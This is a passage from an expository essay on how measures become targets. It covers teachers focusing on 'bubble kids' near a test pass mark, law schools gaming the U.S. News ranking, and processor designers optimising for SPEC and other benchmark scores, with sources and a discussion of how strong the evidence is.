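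A teacher can think this way and still know that the score is not the same as learning. The one who made the comment about 22% and 40% even acknowledged that the weaker child could learn more. But Booher-Jennings also found something closer to surrogation. The district and other institutions around the school defined good teaching as high scores, and teachers came to judge themselves and one another by that definition. Almost all the teachers she interviewed complained that colleagues in earlier grades had not prepared the weakest children. When each classroom has its own pass rate, pupils who arrive unprepared lower their new teacher's rate.

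By Benton's own account, the extra help for bubble kids worked, so he was too harsh in arguing that concentrating on them did nothing except make adults look better. A third-grader who failed the reading test in Texas at that time risked repeating the year, so a few more correct answers could matter a great deal to a child on 64%. The objection is that the pass mark made those answers count far more for the school than a larger improvement by a weaker child. In the newspaper commentary *No Child's mandates failing some students*, Booher-Jennings (2006) blamed the policymakers who judged schools by pass rates and argued that schools should receive credit for every pupil's growth.

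One school can't show how common the practice was, but Benton had talked to dozens of teachers who did some version of it. Education Next's *Accountability Incentives* quotes an instruction from another of Booher-Jennings's articles, which told teachers to colour promising pupils yellow on a chart and to colour both the hopeless cases and "the kids that don't count" red. A teacher in Washington, D.C., wrote in Education Week that the school had offered bubble kids more support and incentives year after year. Booher-Jennings argued in Education Week (2009) that the same sorting had produced an "illusion of spectacular increases in passing rates" in Washington.

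Education Next was right to call most such accounts anecdotal, because people tell reporters about practices that shock them, and a columnist would not have written about a school that helped every student equally. The Chicago test scores, where gains were largest in the middle of the range, are better evidence that the practice was widespread. The Texas study is more useful for understanding how it worked, since test scores cannot show that the PE teacher was giving reading lessons or which students took them.

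### Law schools and a ranking that deans disliked

The magazine U.S. News & World Report's annual ranking of American law schools combined reputation surveys, entrants' test scores, spending, graduates' employment and other measures into one number. No government required schools to care about the ranking, but applicants used it to choose a school. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder spent years asking law schools how it had affected them. They interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members for an article summarised in ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*. Their 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety*, draws on more than 200 interviews, some of them with students, according to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation.

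Admissions officers told researchers they felt pressure to take applicants with high test scores over those with lower scores but other strengths. The ranking used a school's median score on the admission test, the LSAT, so some applicants could help a school's ranking much more than others. Suppose five entrants have scores of 158, 160, 162, 165 and 168, so the median is 162. Replacing the entrant who scored 160 with one who scored 163 raises the median to 163. Replacing the same entrant with one who scored 150 leaves the median at 162. As with the Texas pass mark, the result depends on which side of the line a person falls.

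Schools found ways to raise their median score without turning weaker applicants away. For years U.S. News counted only the scores of full-time entrants, so some schools moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes. Others took them as transfer students in the second year, when their scores no longer counted. Schools also shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to those with high scores, which can change where strong applicants enrol but not how many there are.

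The rankings also counted spending, which encouraged schools to spend more and to stretch the definition of spending. In 2005 the New York Times reported that the University of Illinois law school had listed $8.78 million as the market value of its online legal databases, though it paid a small fraction of that for them. Many schools paid for brochures aimed at the academics and lawyers who filled in the reputation surveys. Espeland and Sauder called the competition a kind of "arms race". If every school spends another million dollars to improve its rank, the order may not change.

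The employment figure in the ranking changed what careers offices did. It measured the share of graduates with jobs nine months after leaving, and for a long time a job waiting tables counted as much as one in a law firm. Staff spent time tracking down graduates to ask whether they were working, when they could have been advising students. Some schools gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs on campus, which meant they counted as employed at the nine-month mark. These jobs may have helped graduates pay the rent, but applicants who took a high employment rate as a sign of a good legal career were misled.

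Deans mostly knew all this. Robert Jerry, dean of law at the University of Florida, said the rankings were "worthless, but we ignore them at our peril", according to Tipping the Scales' *What Deans Say About The Rankings* (2014). In an interview quoted in Above the Law's *The Real Reason Law School Deans Want Al Qaeda To Attack U.S. News* (2016), Espeland and Sauder said that many deans feared losing their jobs over poor numbers, and that the fear was justified because it had happened to others. A dean who refuses to compete for rank, like a compiler vendor that refuses a trick its rivals use, looks worse to everyone who reads only the ranking. When applicants go elsewhere as a result, the school's scores actually fall. But deans who compete for rank also help convince applicants that rank is important.

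Interviews are good evidence of such motives, but deans can blame the ranking for unpopular decisions about scholarships or admissions, and a dean who lost a job after a fall in the ranking may have been failing in other ways. The general account is still credible because people in different jobs at many schools described the same pressures, and because much of the behaviour they described reflected badly on them.

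In November 2022, Yale Law School's dean, Heather Gerken, announced that the school would stop taking part in the U.S. News ranking. Good Authority interviewed Sauder and Espeland about why this mattered. Yale had come first in every edition, so leaving was less risky for it than for a school in fortieth place. Harvard and many others followed, and their joint refusal changed the formula, which no dean could have done alone. U.S. News continued the ranking with publicly available data, but gave less weight to reputation and dropped spending per student.

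### Chips designed to an estimated score

A law school can change its admissions policy within a year, but a processor takes several years to design, and its makers commit to most of its features long before anyone can test it. They therefore estimate its benchmark score at the start. According to SPEC's rules for the 2026 suite, they then track the estimate through increasingly detailed models, from calculations to simulations to a full description of the circuits, and check it against prototypes and eventually the finished product.

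SPEC calls these estimates central to corporate roadmaps, the plans for several generations of products. A roadmap may compare the estimates for successive processors with each other or with a rival's plans. The estimates may influence engineers' decisions for years before customers see a score.

Suppose a chip has room for only one of two improvements. In this invented example, a larger cache would make customers' databases 10% faster and raise the estimated benchmark score by 1%, while a better arithmetic unit would make the databases 1% faster and raise the score by 6%. If the designers must raise the score by 5% to meet the roadmap, they have to choose the arithmetic unit. The resulting processor breaks no rule, and reviewers can't compare it with the chip that would have run databases faster, because that chip was never built. In Mashey's experiments at Silicon Graphics, better memory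 noticeably sped up large programs but barely changed the SPEC score, which suggests that real designers face choices like this.

Engineers describe the same pressure in other parts of the industry. Andrew Grant of Imagination Technologies, which designs graphics processors, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Problem With Benchmarks* that once a graphics benchmark became dominant, companies designed products to get the best score on it. "That distorts what they do," he said. Geoff Tate, who ran the chip company Flex Logix, gave an example from chips that run AI models. Vendors often quoted their speed on ResNet-50, an old image-recognition model that uses images of 224 by 224 pixels. Customers' cameras produced images of a million pixels or more, at least 20 times as many. Because ResNet-50 makes few demands on memory, a chip designed around it could have too little memory bandwidth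 for customers' images.

Roddy Urquhart of the processor company Codasip described how compiler options affect results on CoreMark, a small benchmark for the processors inside appliances and other devices. An elaborate set of options of the kind vendors use raised performance by 14% over a standard setting but made the program 40% larger. The speed score doesn't reflect program size, but such devices often have little memory, so a manufacturer might reasonably prefer the slower version.

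These accounts are weaker evidence than the teacher surveys. They come from a few people whom a trade publication chose to quote, all of whom had products to sell. Tate's company, for example, would have benefited if buyers had judged chips on large images. Not every engineer described benchmarks as a distraction. Dylan Zika of Arm said companies often balance industry benchmarks against internal tests that reflect particular customers' needs. Ravi Subramanian of Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, said designers now have to start from the programs a chip will run. Designing for a benchmark also serves customers if its programs resemble the ones they use.

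Long development times offer one way to check. Designers who began a processor in 2022 would have estimated its score on the 2017 suite, since SPEC did not release the next one until May 2026. The new suite is therefore a second test of that processor, though an imperfect one. The large chip companies sit on SPEC's committee and saw the candidate programs early. They can also still tune their compilers after the hardware is finished, although they can no longer change the cache.
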